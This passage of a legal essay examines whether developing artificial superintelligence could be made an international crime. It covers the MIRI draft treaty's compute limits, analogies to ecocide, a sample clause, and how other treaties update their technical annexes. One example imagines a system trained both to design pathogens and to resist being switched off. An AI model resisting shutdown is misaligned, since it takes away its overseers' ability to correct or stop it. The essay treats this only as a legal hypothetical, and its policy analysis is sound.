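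Proving that aim would still be difficult. Scher and colleagues say that many AI laboratories openly intend to build AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. A developer could admit this but deny trying to build something that could destroy humanity. A prosecutor could argue that any AI that surpassed humans in this way would be able to destroy humanity, as the MIRI drafters evidently believe, but experts disagree, and the accused would be entitled to the benefit of any reasonable doubt.

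The draft also has a wider category, "dangerous AI activities", which covers work that substantially increases the risk that someone will create ASI. The category would apply well before an ASI system existed. However, its full scope depends on other articles and on later changes by the technical body that would run the agreement, so a developer could not tell what was forbidden from the general wording alone.

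### The presumption about unauthorised training

The drafters use a presumption to address the problem of proving aim. A project that violates the limits in Article IV, and that the technical body has not explicitly authorised, "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

The main limits are 10^24 FLOP for a training run and 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. Article IV also requires developers to report runs above 10^22 FLOP, obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and use only listed techniques. It is unclear whether breaking one of these rules would violate a "limit" and trigger the presumption. If the clause appeared in a criminal statute, Article 22(2) would favour the narrower reading, under which only the numerical limits count.

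Such a presumption is unobjectionable between states, where it lets one government act on another's secret training run without first proving why someone ordered it. A criminal trial is different because, under Article 66 of the Rome Statute, the accused is presumed innocent and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Article 67(1)(i) adds that the accused must not face "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal".

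Whether the presumption is compatible with these rules depends on how it works:

- If the accused can rebut it, a developer has to prove that the project had a different aim. This is the onus of rebuttal that Article 67 forbids.
- If the accused cannot rebut it, the aim is no longer part of what the court decides. The real crime is exceeding a limit without permission. The prosecutor can prove that in the ordinary way, but the court would be convicting people of seeking superintelligence when they may have had no such aim.
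- If it only allows judges to infer the aim from the circumstances, it is compatible with both articles. Judges already infer intent from facts, and they would remain free to acquit.

The words "shall be assumed" do not mention rebuttal and fit the second reading best. European human rights law is more flexible on presumptions than the Statute. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a drug-smuggling case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that criminal law may use presumptions if they stay within reasonable limits and respect the rights of the defence. A national court in Europe might therefore accept a rebuttable version that the International Criminal Court could not. Seven-eighths of the member states would have to accept any change to Article 67.

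The facts also give little support to the inference that a developer who exceeds the limit without authorisation plans to build ASI. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, used about 3 × 10^24, and nobody claims that it could destroy humanity. The drafters could fairly answer that the same conduct would mean something different once a treaty was in force. The technical body could approve larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles, so a developer who avoided asking would look suspicious. But the developer might also have broken the rules to save time, protect a trade secret or make money from a forbidden but ordinary product.

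### Ecocide and the dispute over vague words

Ecocide is the closest current comparison, because supporters of criminalizing it also want a general definition for a harm that can take many forms. In 2021, an expert panel convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation defined it as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed by someone who knows the acts are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment.

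Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa adopted this definition in the amendment that they submitted on 9 September 2024. It would become Article 8 ter of the Rome Statute. The text that the ICC Assembly of States Parties circulated explains the main terms as follows:

| Term | Meaning in the proposed amendment |
|---|---|
| Wanton | With reckless disregard for damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits |
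| Severe | Involving "very serious adverse changes, disruption or harm" to any element of the environment |
| Widespread | Extending beyond a limited area, crossing state borders, or affecting an entire ecosystem or species or a large number of people |
| Long-term | Irreversible, or beyond natural recovery within a reasonable period |

A contributor to the ICC Forum argues that these terms have no objective boundaries and leave too much to prosecutors and judges. None of them has a numerical threshold, and the panel expected courts to apply them case by case using the best available science. The definitions add little precision, since they explain "severe" as "very serious" and make "long-term" depend on what period is "reasonable".

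In *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, Killean cautiously supports making ecocide an international crime but sees a problem of legality. International courts have been flexible about legality when the conduct was universally abhorrent, as with forced marriage. She thinks this flexibility is harder to justify for environmental damage, because international law contains few clear prohibitions and often lets each state weigh the environment against its economy. The problem is greater for AI development, because most of the work is lawful everywhere and many people admire it.

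Killean also criticises "wanton", partly because it is hard to prove. The prosecutor must show that the accused knew of the likely damage and went ahead although the damage would clearly outweigh the benefits. She also objects that the test permits very serious damage if the expected benefits are large enough. She would at least replace "clearly excessive" with "excessive", and suggests prohibiting some harms, such as the extinction of a species, regardless of the benefit. Her second objection matters for AI because developers often expect enormous benefits. If judges had to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against cures for many diseases, a developer with optimistic forecasts would have a strong defence.

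Christopher Lentz, another contributor to the same debate, points out that a person could commit ecocide without causing any damage, because a substantial likelihood of damage is enough. He expects some states to find the definition too broad and fears they might refuse to arrest suspects or fund investigations. An AI crime that applied before anyone had suffered harm would probably face the same resistance.

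One of several replies from supporters of the amendment is that the words are not new. A commentary submitted with the proposal traces "severe", "widespread" and "long-term" to treaties of the 1970s and to an existing war crime in Article 8(2)(b)(iv), and "unlawful" and "wanton" to another war crime in Article 8(2)(a)(iv). States have therefore accepted such words before, but the words may still be unclear. Global Voices' *The ongoing efforts to get ecocide recognized at the International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that previous attempts to prosecute environmental destruction at the Court have failed. It also cites analysts who think the standard for the environmental war crime remains ambiguous.

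The commentary defends the balancing test by arguing that building houses, producing food and generating energy can all cause severe damage even when they are the least harmful way available to meet essential needs. Without some test of wrongfulness, the crime could cover all of them. Christina Voigt, a member of the panel, adds that states would have been less likely to support a definition that made no reference to human benefit.

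Rosemary Mwanza, also writing for the ICC Forum, answers the objection about legality. In 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. Mwanza argues that ecocide would cover only the gravest examples of a harm that states must already prevent, so the underlying wrong is less uncertain than critics claim. The argument is helpful but incomplete because, as Corsi points out, breaking an international prohibition is not automatically a crime. It would be weaker still for AI, where no comparable body of international law exists, so an AI treaty would have to come first.

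An AI crime could usefully copy the proposal's mental element. Its drafters decided that the default in Article 30, which requires near certainty about consequences, was too narrow for environmental harm, so they wrote a lower standard into the definition, knowledge of a substantial likelihood of such harm.

The amendment is still pending. On 20 November 2026, Global Voices reported that states had yet to decide whether to advance it formally in the Assembly of States Parties. Adoption would require a two-thirds majority, and the amendment would bind only the states that accepted it. The Court's prosecutors published a policy on environmental damage in December 2025, but it relies on the four existing crimes and does not address ecocide.

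National law has moved faster. Twelve countries have adopted an offence of ecocide or an equivalent, according to a count by the campaign group Stop Ecocide International, cited by Global Voices. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* reports that Mauritius introduced the crime in April 2026, with prison terms of up to ten years, and that Belgium's law came into force on 1 September. General wording has therefore not stopped legislatures from acting, but these laws are too recent to show how courts will handle the vague terms.

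### A sample clause for AI development

The following clause is an invented example, and no state or organisation has proposed it. It borrows the idea of substantial likelihood from the ecocide amendment. The words in bold would be the most open to challenge under Article 22.

A general definition of the crime of prohibited development of artificial intelligence could cover anyone who trains, modifies or combines AI systems, or directs others to do so, with the aim of creating a system capable of causing the deaths of most of humanity. It would also cover anyone who does so knowing there is a substantial likelihood that the work will create such a system. It would be no defence that the person expected the system to be beneficial or to remain under human control. The definition would exempt safety research, as well as work approved in advance by the authority established under the AI treaty.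 The Court could infer aim or knowledge from the scale of the work, its secrecy or the lack of approval, but the burden of proof would remain on the Prosecutor.

Paragraph 2 settles how the definition treats well-meaning developers and avoids a balancing test like the one for ecocide. Paragraph 4 keeps the useful part of the MIRI presumption without requiring the accused to disprove anything. "Most of humanity" is less demanding than the MIRI definition and reasonably clear, since it means more than half. The words in bold are harder to interpret.

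| Words | What the defence could argue | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "training, modifying or combining" | The accused only gave a finished model better tools or more time to work, which changed nothing inside it. | Say "creating by any means", which would cover many more people. |
| "capable" | The system could not have done it alone, or without access that nobody had given it. | State what tools, access and human help to assume. |
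| "substantial likelihood" | The risk was real but too small to be substantial, or nobody could calculate it. | State a minimum probability, although there is no agreed way to measure it. |
| "safety research" | The accused built the dangerous system in order to study it. | Remove the exception and rely on prior approval. |

Killean's main suggestion for defining ecocide would also help judges interpret the word "capable" in an AI clause. She recommends combining a general definition with examples of prohibited acts and a residual category for new ones. In an AI clause, the examples might include training a system both to design pathogens and to resist being switched off. Judges could then compare a new case with a specific example. The examples would become outdated, but the general definition would still apply.

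"Substantial likelihood" would probably cause the most trouble at trial. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A prosecutor could call that substantial, but the defence could point to the other 62% and add that the survey asked about the future of AI in general, not the accused's system.

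The same words could also lead to different verdicts for similar work. Suppose that two laboratories train similar systems. The first has an internal memo that puts the chance of creating a system capable of killing most people at one in five. The managers of the second have always dismissed such fears as fantasy. A prosecutor might win a conviction against the first laboratory's managers but would struggle to prove that the second's knew of the risk, so the clause would give companies an incentive not to study it. The drafters could respond by covering anyone who "should have known", a standard the Statute already uses for military commanders. That would remove the incentive, but people could then go to prison for misjudging a danger on which experts disagree.

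## The case for a technical annex that states update

Terms such as "capable" and "substantial likelihood" are hard to apply to AI because nobody can reliably measure what they describe. A technical annex would tie the crime to facts that people can measure or look up. The Statute would describe the wrong, the annex would set exact limits, and states would revise the annex as the technology changed.

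Suppose the Statute made it a crime to train an AI system with more computing power than a limit in Annex I, knowing that the training exceeded the limit and without permission from the body that runs an AI treaty. Annex I would contain the limits, the method of counting computing power and the date each limit took effect. If engineers found a way to build the same system with a tenth of the computing power, states would change a figure in the annex without amending the definition of the crime.

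Developers could check their plans against the annex before buying chips. A court would treat two laboratories alike if they did the same work, whatever their managers believed about the danger, so companies would have no reason to avoid studying the risk.

Trials would be simpler too. A prosecutor could prove the size of a training run from purchase records and computer logs, and would not need experts to debate the chance of human extinction. Exact limits would also leave less ambiguity, which Article 22(2) requires judges to resolve in favour of the accused. Governments that disagree about whether superintelligence could kill everyone might still agree on a limit, each for its own reasons.

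The MIRI draft agreement already uses an updatable technical annex for duties between states. The same method would work for a crime only if states kept the annex up to date. The Rome Statute has provided for an annex of prohibited weapons since 1998, so there is a record of how states have handled one.

### What Article 8(2)(b)(xx) requires

The weapons annex belongs to the list of war crimes in armed conflicts between states. In the text that the ICC publishes, Article 8(2)(b)(xx) makes it a crime to employ a weapon or method of warfare that meets all of these conditions:

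1. **Effects.** The weapon is of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or is inherently indiscriminate, in violation of the law of armed conflict.
2. **Comprehensive prohibition.** International law already prohibits the weapon comprehensively. The Statute does not define "comprehensive".
3. **Listing.** States have added the weapon to an annex by an amendment under Articles 121 and 123.

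Whether nuclear weapons meet the second condition is now disputed. The Coalition for the ICC, a campaign group, argues that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 22 January 2021, prohibits them comprehensively, as earlier treaties prohibit chemical and biological weapons. The states that possess nuclear weapons have not joined that treaty and are unlikely to accept that it settles the point. An AI annex that followed the same pattern would face this difficulty from the start, because no treaty comprehensively prohibits any kind of AI development.

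The third condition is the hardest to meet in practice. Under Article 121, any member state may propose an amendment by sending the text to the UN Secretary-General, who circulates it. At least three months later, the Assembly of States Parties decides by a majority of those voting whether to take it up. If the Assembly cannot reach consensus, adoption requires two-thirds of all member states, currently 84 of 125. States must then ratify or accept the amendment. Article 123 applies the same rules on adoption and entry into force to amendments considered at a review conference.

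It is unclear which states a new entry in the annex would bind, and states have never had to settle the question. Under Article 121(5), an amendment to Articles 5 to 8 takes effect only for the states that accept it, one year after each accepts. Under Article 121(4), other amendments take effect for every member state one year after seven-eighths of them, or 110 states, have accepted. The annex would be part of the Statute but not of Article 8, so, read literally, paragraph 4 would apply. But a new entry would widen a crime in Article 8, and a state that had rejected it would argue that paragraph 5 protects its nationals.

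On either reading, adding a weapon to the annex is at least as hard as adding a new crime to Article 8. The annex therefore lacks the main advantage of a technical list, which is that states can change it more easily than the treaty.

### The 1998 compromise and the empty annex

The procedure is slow because the annex began as a way to postpone an argument. At the Rome conference, negotiators considered a general ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and a specific ban on chemical and biological weapons. According to Alex Whiting, a former senior member of the Court's prosecution service quoted in Kevin Jon Heller's *The Rome Statute Does Not Criminalise Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Opinio Juris, 2015), negotiators limited the general ban to weapons listed in an annex so that it would not cover nuclear weapons. They then dropped the ban on chemical and biological weapons, apparently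 because some of them thought it unfair to punish the use of weapons that poorer countries might acquire while sparing those of the nuclear powers. They also left out anti-personnel landmines, because the treaty banning them was only a year old.

States had long prohibited poison, poisonous gases and expanding bullets, and the conference kept a separate crime for each. India, which had tested nuclear weapons that May, had proposed naming them in the text. According to the Acronym Institute (1998), India complained after its proposal failed that the Statute did not list any weapon of mass destruction.

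States appear never to have adopted the annex. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Informal compilation of proposals to amend the Rome Statute* (2015) includes Mexico's proposal to criminalise the use of nuclear weapons, in which Mexico argued that the provision was "in practice, inoperative" because states had not adopted an annex. The amendments that states adopted in 2017 and 2019 did not create one.

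Because of this gap, lawyers have looked for the missing crimes elsewhere in Article 8. Whiting and others argue that the crime of employing "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" covers most chemical and biological weapons on its plain wording. Heller replies that states tried to criminalise those weapons in 1998 and failed, and that judges should not give the words a meaning the drafters rejected. He accepts that using such weapons to attack civilians is already a war crime, so the disagreement concerns their use against soldiers.

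A critic of annexes would say that states promised to fill this list and then neglected it for more than a quarter of a century. A supporter would answer that the dispute over nuclear weapons blocked this particular annex and that AI limits would raise different issues. That reply has some force, but the 2017 amendments weaken it, because states agreed to criminalise several weapons and still did not use the annex.

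### The separate weapons crimes of 2010 and 2017

At the first review conference, held in Kampala, Uganda, in 2010, states adopted a Belgian proposal to extend the existing crimes of using poison, gases and expanding bullets to civil wars. The amendment added no new kind of weapon. By 9 October 2017, 34 states had ratified it, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties.

Belgium and a group of other states had also proposed new weapons crimes in 2009, and their early drafts defined each weapon by reference to the treaty that banned it. For example, one crime was employing chemical weapons "as defined by and in violation of" the Chemical Weapons Convention. The sponsors later noticed that, because of the words "in violation of", the crime might not cover soldiers of a state that accepted the amendment but had never joined the Convention, since those soldiers could not violate it. They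 suggested keeping only "as defined by".

By 2017, they had given up these references altogether. The text that Belgium put forward described four kinds of weapon in the Statute's own words and did not include chemical weapons:

- weapons that use microbial or other biological agents, or toxins
- anti-personnel mines
- weapons that injure mainly by fragments that X-rays cannot detect
- laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness

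The Assembly's working group on amendments discussed the proposal at seven meetings between February and October 2017. Most delegations that spoke supported it, but a few objected on principle. They argued that the Statute should make conduct a war crime only if customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states, already treated it as criminal. Others said that negotiators had considered three of these weapons in Rome and left them out as part of a careful balance. Some feared that further amendments would bind different states to different crimes and discourage new members. Some also thought that the Court had more urgent problems, including states' threats to withdraw.

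Supporters replied that nothing in the Statute limited amendments to customary crimes. They argued that the 1998 text had already gone beyond customary law by criminalising the recruitment of children and attacks on peacekeepers. They added that new members could ratify the original Statute without the amendments.

The chair could not circulate the text as an agreed proposal, so Belgium submitted it in its own name, and the UN Secretary-General sent it to all member states on 15 August 2017. The working group reached a compromise that December, during the session of the ICC Assembly of States Parties. According to the Assembly, the group recommended the crimes on biological weapons, undetectable fragments and blinding lasers, and kept landmines on its agenda. Some delegations still doubted the need for new crimes but did not block consensus, and one formally dissociated itself from the decision.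 The Assembly adopted the three crimes on 14 December.

The omission of landmines is surprising if the choice depended on support for the underlying treaty. In November 2014, 162 states belonged to the landmine treaty, but only 103 belonged to the protocol on blinding lasers and 113 to the protocol on undetectable fragments. The working group's report does not explain the choice. One possible reason is that armies still use mines and have little use for the other two weapons. If that is right, states find it easiest to criminalise technologies they do not want, which is a bad sign for a crime covering the most valuable AI systems.

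The argument about customary law would also be harder to answer in the case of AI, because supporters of the weapons crimes could at least point to treaties with more than a hundred parties.

### Which states the new crimes bind

The three new weapons crimes apply only to states that have accepted them. Under the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Resolution on amendments to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2017), the same principle protects states outside the Court, and each member state may accept all or only some of the crimes.

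In *Why the New Weapons Amendments (Should) Apply to Non-States Parties*, published on Opinio Juris, Heller disputes the protection for non-states parties. He notes that it appears only in the preamble to the resolution, whereas states wrote a similar exemption for the crime of aggression into the Statute itself. He concludes that the prosecutor could charge, for example, a Russian who used a biological weapon in a member state that had accepted the amendment. The opposing argument is that judges interpret a treaty in its context, which includes the preamble. The Court has not had to decide the question.

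If Article 121(5) governed an AI annex, every revision could leave states with different limits. Suppose State A accepts a new, lower limit and State B keeps the old one. An engineer from State B then trains a model in State A that exceeds the new limit but not the old one. The Court could not convict the engineer, even though the data centre is in a state that accepted the change. Heller gave the same answer when a reader asked him an equivalent question about weapons. After several revisions, a company could choose its staff and its data centre according to which version of the annex applied to them.

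### The Statute punishes using weapons

All these provisions concern the use of a weapon. Article 8(2)(b)(xx) applies to "employing" listed weapons, and so do the crimes added in 2010 and 2017. A scientist who develops a biological weapon in peacetime commits none of these crimes, although the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop such weapons.

States knowingly left preparations out of the crime. An early version of the Belgian proposal would have covered "any military preparations to use chemical weapons". After other states commented on it, the sponsors suggested removing those words because the existing weapons crimes covered only use.

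Aggression comes closer to a crime of preparation, because Article 8 bis covers the "planning, preparation, initiation or execution" of an act of aggression. However, the Elements of Crimes require that the act of aggression took place, so a general who planned an invasion that never happened would not have committed the completed crime.

An annex could still supply the technical limits for an AI crime, but the Statute would have to prohibit development expressly.

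### The chemical weapons schedules and the 2019 revision

Other treaties have lists that states do revise. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules of chemicals, which determine the declarations that governments must make and the sites that inspectors may visit. Under *Article XV* of the Convention, states can change the schedules without ratifying anything, in these steps:

1. Any party sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty. The Director-General circulates it and has 60 days to assess its consequences.
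2. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend approval or rejection.
3. If no party objects within another 90 days, the recommendation becomes the decision.
4. If any party objects, the Conference of all the parties decides at its next session.
5. An approved change takes effect for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, unless the Council recommends or the Conference decides on a different period.

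Amending the Convention itself is much harder. An amendment fails if any state votes against it, and every state that votes for it must ratify it. The quicker procedure can change the schedules, but it can change other annex provisions only on administrative or technical matters.

States used it after the Novichok poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Four months later, Dawn Sturgess died after spraying herself with what she thought was perfume, from a discarded bottle that she and Charlie Rowley had found (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020, *Updating the CWC*).

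The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals on 16 October 2018, as recorded in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia made a rival proposal for five families. According to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), the Council approved the joint proposal on 14 January 2019 but did not adopt the Russian one on 25 February, because many states doubted that its fifth family met the criteria. On 9 April, Russia objected to the approval of the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one, so both proposals went to the Conference.

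Russia then revised its fifth family, and the United States and Britain reacted favourably. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia dropped its opposition to the joint proposal once other states had accepted Russia's own proposal. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, the date given in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

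The change entered into force 600 days after the joint proposal. If nobody had objected, the Council's approval would have become final in mid-April 2019 and taken effect in about mid-October. By objecting, Russia delayed the change by almost eight months and gained time to bargain for its own list. A government that wanted to protect its leading company could use the same tactic in an AI treaty.

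The schedules also have a limited role in criminal law. Because the Convention uses a general-purpose criterion, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the OPCW text. Listing a chemical mainly triggers inspection and restricts who may make it and for what purpose.

Changes to an annex apply to defendants through national law, and some states adopt them automatically. An act of the Government of Kiribati, for example, defines "the Convention" to include later changes to the annexes once they bind the country. Elsewhere, the national and international dates can differ. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the new schedule came into force for Canada, almost eight months after the OPCW's date. If criminal liability depends on a list, its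 drafters should make clear which date applies.

### The drug schedules

The UN drug conventions show that states can revise a list every year. The 1961 convention covers drugs such as opium, cocaine and cannabis, and the 1971 convention covers psychotropic substances such as amphetamines. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body with 53 member states, decides which substances to list.

*Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, sets out the steps for changing the lists of controlled substances. A party or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose a change. A committee of independent experts advises WHO on how addictive and harmful the substance is and whether it has medical uses, and the Commission then votes.

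The two conventions divide power between the experts and the states differently. Under the 1961 convention, the Commission can only accept or reject WHO's recommendation, and it decides by a simple majority of the members voting for or against. Under the 1971 convention, the Commission must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings, but it can weigh economic, social and legal factors and reach a different decision. Decisions under that convention need the votes of two-thirds of the Commission, or 36 members.

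A listing under the 1961 convention takes effect for each state on the day it receives notice of the decision. Under the 1971 convention, a listing takes effect 180 days after the date of the notice. A state that disagrees has 90 days under the 1961 convention, or 180 under the 1971 convention, to ask the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) to review the decision, which stands in the meantime. The 1971 convention also lets a state declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying every control to a new substance, but it must still apply some.

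The Commission uses these powers regularly. It placed 23 substances under control at its 67th session (ECOSOC, *Commission on Narcotic Drugs*, 2025) and six at its 68th (ECOSOC, *Commission on Narcotic Drugs*, 2026). The totals cover all three UN drug conventions, including one from 1988 on the chemicals used to make drugs. In March 2026 the Commission added three more substances, two of them synthetic opioids linked to overdose deaths (WHO, 2026).

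WHO's expert committee usually meets in October and the Commission votes the following March, so a routine listing takes about five months from expert review to vote. The two opioids came under the 1961 convention, so their listing took effect as soon as states received notice. The third substance, a synthetic cannabinoid, came under the 1971 convention, so its listing could not take effect before September 2026.

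Controversial changes take much longer. WHO launched a review of cannabis on 2 December 2016, and the Commission voted exactly four years later, as *CND monitor* (2022) records. The Commission removed cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 convention, the strictest category, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention. The proposal would have failed under the 1971 convention's two-thirds rule. Cannabis remained in Schedule I, so the vote did not legalise it.

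Both conventions require states to punish serious breaches under national law, and states usually have to take a further step before a new listing has criminal effect. In the United Kingdom, for example, Parliament approves an order that changes the list of controlled drugs. In the United States, the Attorney General can control a drug by order when the 1961 convention requires it. A dealer therefore faces trial under a national list that the government has published and a national court can review.

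The drug schedules resemble an AI annex more closely than the chemical schedules do, because whether a person has committed an offence often depends on whether a substance is listed. They also apply to suppliers who respond to each ban by inventing something slightly different. However, the system's speed depends on a permanent expert committee that examines existing substances, while an AI annex would often have to set limits for systems nobody has built yet.

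Trinidad and Tobago and Belize have proposed adding a crime of international drug trafficking to the Rome Statute. It would cover large-scale, cross-border trade "contrary to the provisions of" the drug conventions, if the trade threatened the peace, order and security of a state or region. A person's guilt before the Court could then depend on a schedule that the Commission changes every year. The proposal was before the Assembly's working group by 2015, but the sponsors gave no update in 2017, and states have not adopted it.

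### The list of treaties in the Terrorist Financing Convention

The 1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism has a different kind of list. Its annex names nine treaties on crimes such as hijacking aircraft, taking hostages and bombing public places. Under Article 2, a person commits an offence by unlawfully and wilfully providing or collecting money, intending or knowing that it will be used for a crime under one of those treaties.

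Under Article 23, any party may propose adding a treaty that is open to all states, is in force and has been joined by at least 22 parties to the Convention. The addition is adopted unless one-third of the parties object in writing within 180 days. It takes effect 30 days after the 22nd party ratifies the addition, and only for the parties that have ratified it.

An addition could take effect in as little as 210 days, but none appears to have taken effect, even though states have had suitable candidates, including the 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism. The rule on objections is therefore untested, and the requirement of 22 ratifications may have removed much of the procedure's benefit.

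When a state joins the Convention, it may declare that the annex, as applied to it, excludes any listed treaty it has not joined. This respects each state's consent, but financing the same act can then be an offence under the Convention in one country and not in another.

Article 4 obliges each state to make terrorist financing a crime in its national law, so this list also applies to defendants through national legislation. An AI annex could copy the procedure for updating the list more easily than the list's content, because a limit on training compute is only a number, while each treaty on the list already defines its own crimes in full.

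### How the procedures compare

| List | Who proposes | Who decides | Can a state object? | Time from proposal to effect | Route into criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute weapons annex | Any member state | The Assembly or a review conference, by consensus or two-thirds of member states; ratification follows | It can refuse to ratify, but the effect of refusing is unclear | Never used | Direct, through the Court |
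| New weapons crimes in the Rome Statute | Any member state | The same | Yes; the crime then does not apply to its nationals or territory | Proposed October 2009, adopted December 2017, in force for each state one year after it accepts | Direct, through the Court |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Any party | Executive Council, or the Conference if a party objects | Yes, but the Conference can overrule it | 16 October 2018 to 7 June 2020, or 600 days | National law |
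| 1961 drug schedules | Any party or WHO | Commission, by simple majority | It can ask ECOSOC for a review within 90 days | About five months from expert review to vote in routine cases, then effective on notice; four years to a vote for cannabis | National law |
| 1971 drug schedules | Any party or WHO | Commission, by two-thirds | It can ask for a review within 180 days and claim a partial exemption | About five months to a vote in routine cases, then at least 180 days | National law |
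| Terrorist Financing Convention annex | Any party | Adopted unless one-third of parties object; 22 ratifications follow | Yes; the addition binds only parties that ratify it | At least 210 days; apparently never used | National law |

The table suggests that whether a change needs ratification matters more than the voting rule. States have revised the chemical and drug schedules, where changes need no ratification. Changes to the weapons annex and the list of terrorism treaties do need it, and both lists appear unchanged since the 1990s. With so few examples, other explanations are possible. For instance, drug makers constantly invent new products, while new terrorism treaties are rare.

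These delays would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a state proposed a tighter AI training limit on 1 January 2030. At the pace of the 2019 chemical revision, the limit would take effect on 24 August 2031. At the pace of the weapons crimes adopted in 2017, states would adopt the limit in early 2038, and it would bind the first of them a year later. Only the routine drug procedure would produce a decision within months.

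### What an AI annex would have to copy

The weapons annex lacks several features that have kept other lists in use. An AI annex would need at least the following.

- **A starting list.** The chemical, drug and terrorism lists all had entries from the day their treaties took effect. The negotiators in Rome left the weapons annex for later, and later never came. States should agree on the first AI limits at the same time as the crime.
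- **A separate procedure for technical changes.** States could keep full amendment and ratification for the definition of the crime and allow a vote of the Assembly to change the figures. The text would have to say what counts as technical, because lowering a limit enough could turn ordinary research into a crime.
- **Expert advice with a defined role.** The 1971 drug convention offers a sensible division, in which experts settle the scientific facts and states decide what to do about them. The Court has no scientific body of this kind, so the experts would probably have to come from the organisation that runs an AI treaty.
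- **Deadlines.** The OPCW's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. The Assembly's working group has no such limit and considered the Belgian proposals for years.
- **A high threshold for objections.** Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can send a proposal to the full Conference. The one-third rule in the Terrorist Financing Convention would make it harder for a single government to delay a change.
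- **One version for everybody.** Changes to the chemical schedules bind all parties on the same day. A patchwork of limits would let developers move to the most permissive country.
- **A clear starting date, with notice.** A period of 180 days would give developers time to read the new limit and stop prohibited work. It would also give them time to finish a run that was about to become illegal. To prevent this, states could shorten the period or prohibit continuing a run after the new limit takes effect.

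The 1961 drug convention also allows the Commission to impose controls provisionally while experts assess a substance. A similar power could be useful if a new training method suddenly made existing limits ineffective. It would be safer to use provisional limits to suspend a licence or order a pause than to imprison someone, since the experts might decide a few months later that the limit was unnecessary.

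Adding these features to the Rome Statute would be difficult. To make changes to the annex bind every member without ratification, states would have to depart from Article 121. The safest way would be to amend Article 121, which would require acceptance by 110 states. They could instead write a special procedure into the article that creates the AI crime, so that each state that accepted the article would also accept the procedure. A defendant could still argue that this procedure evaded the ordinary amendment rules, and judges would have to decide whether a crime may depend on a list that changes in this way.

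States may also be unwilling to give up so much control. They have accepted quick changes to chemical and drug lists, but they enforce those lists through their own legislatures, prosecutors and courts. No treaty in the table allows an international court to try someone for breaching a list that other states can change by a vote. The weapons annex could have led to international trials, but only after states had adopted each entry as a full amendment. An annex would therefore be easier to adopt in an AI treaty that national courts enforce.

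Supporters who still want the Court to try these cases have one simpler option under the existing Statute, which lets the Assembly amend the Elements of Crimes by a two-thirds vote without ratification by any state.

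## The case for putting the details in the Elements of Crimes

In December 2017, the ICC Assembly of States Parties added three weapons crimes to the Rome Statute and adopted the matching Elements of Crimes in the same resolution. Under that resolution, the new crimes needed ratification, but the Elements needed only the Assembly's vote.

Supporters of an AI crime could use the same shortcut. States would ratify one article prohibiting a kind of AI development in general terms, and the Elements would specify the amount of training compute and how to count it. If the figure went out of date, the Assembly could change it at its next annual session.

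Under Article 9 of the Statute, any member state, the judges acting by an absolute majority, or the Prosecutor may propose changes to the Elements. Adoption takes two-thirds of all members, currently 84 of 125, so staying away has the same effect as voting against. Article 9 contains no waiting period and no right to opt out. The technical body running an AI treaty could not propose a new limit itself and would need a member state or the Prosecutor to do so.

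The Elements must be consistent with the Statute, and they only help to interpret crimes that the Statute already contains. States would therefore still have to amend the Statute to create the AI crime. They would also have to extend Article 9 to cover it, as they did for aggression in 2010. It is also unproven that states can update the Elements quickly, because they appear to have changed them only when adding new crimes.

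### Whether judges must follow the Elements

For each crime, the ICC's *Elements of Crimes* normally lists the accused's conduct first, then the results and circumstances, and finally the wider context. Where an Element does not mention a state of mind, the default rule in Article 30 applies.

Article 21 requires the Court to apply the Statute, the Elements and the Rules of Procedure and Evidence "in the first place", before any other law, although the wording of Article 9, that the Elements "shall assist" the judges in interpreting and applying the crimes, sounds like advice. Whether the Elements bind judges matters for AI because a limit on training compute would give developers little security if judges could ignore it.

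The drafting history supports the weaker reading, that the Elements do not bind judges. Herman von Hebel reported in 2001 that there was never a majority for binding Elements during the negotiations, and that all delegations accepted them only once the text made clear that they would assist the Court and had to be consistent with the Statute. *A Call to Arms* (Grover 2010) accordingly describes the Elements as an authoritative but non-binding aid that judges must consider. Grover also notes that supporters of having Elements, citing an American paper of 1998, said they would give practical force to the principle of legality. It is hard to see how they could do that if judges need not follow them.

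### The Al Bashir decision

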